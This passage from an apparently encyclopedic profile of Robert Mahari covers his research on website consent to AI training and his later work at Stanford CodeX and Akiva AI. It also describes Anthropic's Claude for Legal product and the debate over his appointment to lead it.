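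In this count, a site is restricted if it fully blocks any one of the AI companies or web archives the team tracked, so the totals overstate the restrictions most developers faced. Among the largest sites in C4, those blocking OpenAI held 25.9 percent of tokens, compared with 13.3 percent for Anthropic, 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent for Meta. Some of the difference probably reflects which companies site owners had heard of. The team also found that 4.5 percent of websites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognize but did not block its real crawler.

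Terms of service restricted far more, between 45 and 55 percent of tokens, but this estimate is uncertain. For RefinedWeb, the margin of error is plus or minus 30 percentage points, compared with about two for robots.txt.

### Newer measurements

Later studies count websites instead of tokens, so their results don't directly extend these figures. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most-visited sites in September 2025 and found that 10.6 percent fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand. The share was 34.2 percent among news outlets, 55 percent among those a rating service considered highly factual, and under 4 percent among those it considered least factual. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap, with 60 percent of reputable news sites blocking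 at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites.

*Consent in Crisis* had predicted that crawlers which respect these files would lose news and other carefully edited text. FineWeb, a large English dataset filtered from Common Crawl, shows some sign of this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of its text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent between its 2020 and 2025 releases. But the share that an automated rater judged educational rose slightly, so the losses had not lowered quality by that measure.

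For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in October 2026 under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Only 0.7 percent of the German sites and 3.8 percent of the Czech ones opted out of AI training, with the other three countries in between. In the Czech Republic, 78 percent of the opt-outs came from default settings of companies that host or run websites for others, so many owners there may never have made the choice recorded in their robots.txt file. Longpre and colleagues had used these files to measure what website administrators intend, which is more reliable for a big newspaper than for a small online shop.

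### From paying creators to the risk of paywalls

Mahari told Pondering AI that the research on websites changed his thinking about copyright. He had first thought that, rightly or wrongly, developers had already scraped the web, and that trying to pay creators retroactively would take a lot of effort and would not work. Some of this view remains in *Discit ergo est*, where he and Longpre consider licenses realistic for finetuning datasets because there are relatively few of them, and mention the criticism that nobody could license the whole web.

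Mahari had not considered how websites would respond. If the law gives publishers little protection, they can protect themselves effectively with a paywall. Unlike a robots.txt file, a paywall also shuts out people. He calls this "paywallification" and sees it as a consequence that nobody involved really intended.

The mechanism is plausible, but the audit is weak evidence for it. About 25 percent of the largest sites had paywalls, compared with under 2 percent of the randomly chosen sites. Those figures come from a single point in time, and newspapers had reasons to charge readers long before ChatGPT. The team tracked robots.txt files and terms of service over the years, but in the paper they present the growth of paywalls only as something they expected.

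Mahari changed his mind about the harm of leaving creators unprotected, but he hasn't said that he now thinks retroactive payment would work. He observed that copyright is meant to support science and the useful arts and that doing so now might require new policies, but he didn't propose any.

AI search adds to the pressure on publishers. *Consent in Crisis* compared web data with a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that news sites supplied nearly 40 percent of the text from C4's largest domains, while fewer than 1 percent of the conversations were about news. That suggested chatbots were not competing with newspapers, which would help a fair use defense, though the paper warned against relying on it. By March 2025, Mahari was pointing to people who let an AI system search the web and summarize the results. They never visit the publisher's site, so the publisher loses income even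 if no model trains on the article.

He was also trying to apply regulation by design to copyright by building image models that cannot produce pictures too similar to protected ones in their training data. The model would have to learn what people consider too similar, but people turned out to be inconsistent about it. Mahari joked that the project might show that "copyright might be fake because juries are really not consistent".

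## Work at Stanford, Akiva AI and Anthropic since 2025

In his recent jobs, Mahari has moved away from training data and back towards the lawyers he first wanted to build tools for. He was associate director of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, where he led research on AI and law intended for practical use. He later became a non-residential fellow there and helped lead the center's research group.

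He also founded Akiva AI, which builds custom AI tools for law firms and companies' legal departments and trains their staff. Artificial Lawyer calls it a small startup. He has co-chaired a subcommittee on generative AI and the law at the New York City Bar Association, and he organizes academic workshops during the World Economic Forum through Leading Beyond Boundaries, a group he co-founded. Harvard University lists him as a teacher in Leading AI Transformation in Legal Practice, a four-day, $14,900 program at its law school on managing AI investments.

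The public record has few exact dates for these roles.

| Role | Best available date | Since he joined Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Associate director, CodeX | In the past tense on his speaker page for Stanford's FutureLaw 2026 conference | Over |
| Non-residential fellow, CodeX | Current in August 2026 | Unclear |
| Founder and CEO, Akiva AI | Current in August 2026 | Unclear |
| Co-chair, New York City Bar subcommittee | Current on the FutureLaw 2026 page | Unclear |
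| Teacher, Harvard executive program | Session starting December 1, no year given | Unclear |
| Head of Claude for Legal, Anthropic | From August 2026 | Current |

Anthropic doesn't appear in his biographies at Stanford Law School and Harvard, so they were probably written before he took the job. Artificial Lawyer described him as a CodeX fellow with his own startup when it reported the appointment, but that shows only what he was doing when he was hired. Whether he kept his earlier roles matters most for Akiva, because its customers are the same kinds of firms and legal departments that he now serves for Anthropic.

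### Claude for Legal

The product he joined grew out of internal tools that Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, had built for the company's legal team. LawNext dates the first public version, a single plugin, to January 2026, but Pike said in Artificial Lawyer's *AL Interview* (2026) that it came out in February. The plugin briefly unsettled the share prices of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which all sell legal information. Pike said that legal staff then came to use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's workspace for longer tasks, over three times as much as any other job function.

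Anthropic launched the full product on May 12, 2026, and described its parts in Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026):

- A skill is a set of reusable instructions, such as a company's rules for reviewing contracts.
- A connector links Claude to other software, such as a document store or a research database.
- A plugin bundles skills and connectors for one type of legal work.

Suppose a supplier sends a company a contract to sign. With the Commercial Legal plugin, the work might go like this:

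1. During setup, the plugin asks the company's lawyer for its playbook (the terms it prefers and the fallbacks it will accept) and for the people who must approve exceptions.
2. Claude fetches the contract through a connector, perhaps from the document system iManage, which applies the company's usual access permissions.
3. In Microsoft Word, Claude compares each clause with the playbook, proposes edits as tracked changes and explains its reasons.
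4. If the supplier has capped its liability below the company's minimum, Claude refers the clause to the right person with a summary in plain language.
5. In Outlook, Claude drafts a cover note for the reply, using what it already knows from the work in Word.

The lawyer reviews the result and remains responsible for it. Anthropic promises in *Claude for legal teams* that, by default, it does not train on content from customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. A lawyer with a personal subscription would need to check that plan's terms.

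Nine of the 12 launch plugins cover areas of practice, including employment, privacy, mergers and litigation. Of the other three, one drills law students for exams, one tracks clients and deadlines for legal clinics, and one finds third-party skills and checks their security and licenses before installing them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) described the launch as an attempt to become a major direct seller of legal technology. That puts Anthropic in an awkward position with some of its partners. Thomson Reuters, for example, connects Claude to its Westlaw research database but also sells its own AI products.

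Connectors are also Anthropic's main answer to invented citations. A few weeks before the launch, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a judge for a hallucination in a bankruptcy filing. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* that Anthropic wants Claude to draw on sources such as Westlaw or CourtListener, a public archive of court opinions, instead of answering from memory. Mahari, Pentland and South argued for much the same approach in 2023. Another connector, Descrybe, lets lawyers check how later courts have treated a decision, a feature Mahari and his co-authors had wished for in "The Law and NLP".

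Even with the right sources, a model can misquote a real case or cite it for a point it does not support. In October, Anthropic released a tool to look for such errors.

### What the product offers people without a lawyer

Anthropic named 22 connector partners in May and listed four of them under public service. Courtroom5 guides people who represent themselves in court, who make up roughly 80 percent of civil litigants by Anthropic's figure. BoardWise helps licensed professionals who have to answer to a state board, and Descrybe and the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, offer legal research. Legal aid clinics, public defenders and similar nonprofits can apply for large discounts.

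LawSites' *Claude for Legal and Access to Justice* (2026) judged that this part of the launch could have more impact than the rest, but noted that Anthropic had aimed most of the announcement at law firms, legal departments and technology companies, which are more lucrative customers. The discounts look like the more dependable benefit, since legal aid offices already know which clients they are turning away, whereas a tenant facing eviction would have to use Claude and then find the right connector.

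### Additions since May

Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) announced the largest set of additions on October 28. Artifacts are interactive tools, such as trackers and dashboards, that a legal team can adapt and share. The first six do the following:

- check a document's quotations and citations against its sources;
- compare the law on one topic across states or countries;
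- show open cases with their next steps and deadlines;
- flag contract clauses that differ from a company's standard terms;
- place upcoming regulations on a timeline;
- put the main terms of many contracts into one table.

Anthropic had also added more than 60 legal connectors since May, including Bloomberg Law. It said it was funding public interest groups that build artifacts for access to justice, as well as programs that teach law students to build with Claude. Mahari had been at the company for less than three months, so others may have started much of this work before he arrived.

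By then Anthropic was competing with legal products from Google (released in August), OpenAI (September) and Microsoft (October). Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, finds that all four companies take essentially the same approach, combining legal skills with connections to specialist software. They also share many partners. Harvey, iManage, Courtroom5 and Descrybe work with both Anthropic and Microsoft, so connecting to them gives Anthropic little advantage over Microsoft. Microsoft also owns Word, where lawyers already do much of their drafting.

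### Mahari's account of the job

News of Mahari's appointment came in early August. He joined Pike's team, though it is unclear how the two divide the work. In the statement Artificial Lawyer printed, Mahari said he would shape how Claude serves law firms, legal departments and legal technology companies "from product to GTM". GTM means "go to market", which covers sales and marketing. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic hires Robert Mahari as head of Claude for Legal* (2026) describes this as something he will help those customers do, but in his own sentence the phrase describes the range of his work.

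He wants to show lawyers what the technology can do, which he calls the "art of the possible", and to learn from them. He describes Claude for Legal as a set of building blocks that Anthropic is designing with lawyers. He wants legal education and access to justice to be central to the change.

Mahari, then a new Anthropic employee, also said that lawyers are highly engaged users of Cowork, that large companies get immense value from it, and that Anthropic's models lead a recent benchmark of legal reasoning by Legora, a legal AI company. Lichtenberg reports that Legora builds on Claude. Harvey does too, and the Claude model available at the May launch scored 90.9 percent on Harvey's own benchmark. Both companies have good reason to find out which model works best, but they are also Anthropic's business partners, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

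### The dispute over his lack of practice

Some lawyers objected to the appointment at once. One asked on social media, "So they hired someone who's never worked at a law firm?" Mahari had worked at two, but only as an intern and for four months in total. The objection has some force, because practice teaches things that are hard to learn from outside, such as how much checking a junior's draft needs before a partner will sign it. Lawyers may not think to mention such things to a product designer because they find them obvious.

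Richard Tromans, the founder of Artificial Lawyer, replied that people who raise this kind of objection are wrong "99% of the time". He gave no data for the figure but offered two arguments. First, good legal software depends on other skills: listening to lawyers, keeping the tool out of their way, making it reliable under pressure, and improving it as their needs change. A company that lacks inside knowledge can employ people who translate what lawyers say.

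Tromans went further and argued that experience can be a handicap. Society needs a legal system that works, but it doesn't need lawyers to keep working as they do now, and someone with a long career in a firm may find that hard to see. He borrowed a comparison from Marcelo Moura, a lawyer qualified in England and Brazil. A nineteenth-century whaler knew a great deal about whales but perhaps little about the energy business, even though cities bought whale oil only for light.

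Kevin O'Keefe, who was a trial lawyer in Wisconsin for 17 years before he founded the legal publishing company LexBlog, also defended the choice. In *Need the head of Anthropic’s “Claude for Legal” have experience practicing law?*, O'Keefe (2026) doubts Tromans's suggestion that the world might manage with ten lawyers. But he sees many advantages in having someone other than a lawyer lead this work, especially technical skill and a passion for access to the law. His view that the job doesn't require a lawyer carries some weight because he was one himself, though he lists only advantages and doesn't consider what Mahari might overlook.

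Together the replies make a good case that long practice is not necessary, but they don't show that lacking it has no drawbacks. If a company needs translators, someone still has to have the knowledge that comes from practice, and some of it will be lost before it reaches the person in charge. Pike can supply part of it, although LawNext's short account of his career mentions Facebook, Slack and Anthropic but no law firm.

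The whaling comparison would better suit a product that replaced lawyers' current way of working, as electric light replaced whale oil lamps. So far, Anthropic mostly sells tools that improve how lawyers already work. The tools run inside Word, follow each firm's own playbook and leave the lawyer in charge, so building them requires considerable knowledge of legal practice.

Mahari seems to accept much of this. He wrote in his statement that the expertise that matters most "sits with practitioners". His critics overlooked that he already had legal teams as customers through Akiva. Much will depend on which practitioners he listens to. The law firm leaders he and his co-authors surveyed for "The Law and NLP" probably don't spend most of their time comparing contract clauses.

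### Training data and his new employer

Mahari helped lead audits of whether websites consent to AI training, and he now works for Anthropic, which authors have sued over its training data in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He did not mention training data or consent in his statement on joining the company. No talks or interviews by him from between September and early December 2026 have been found.
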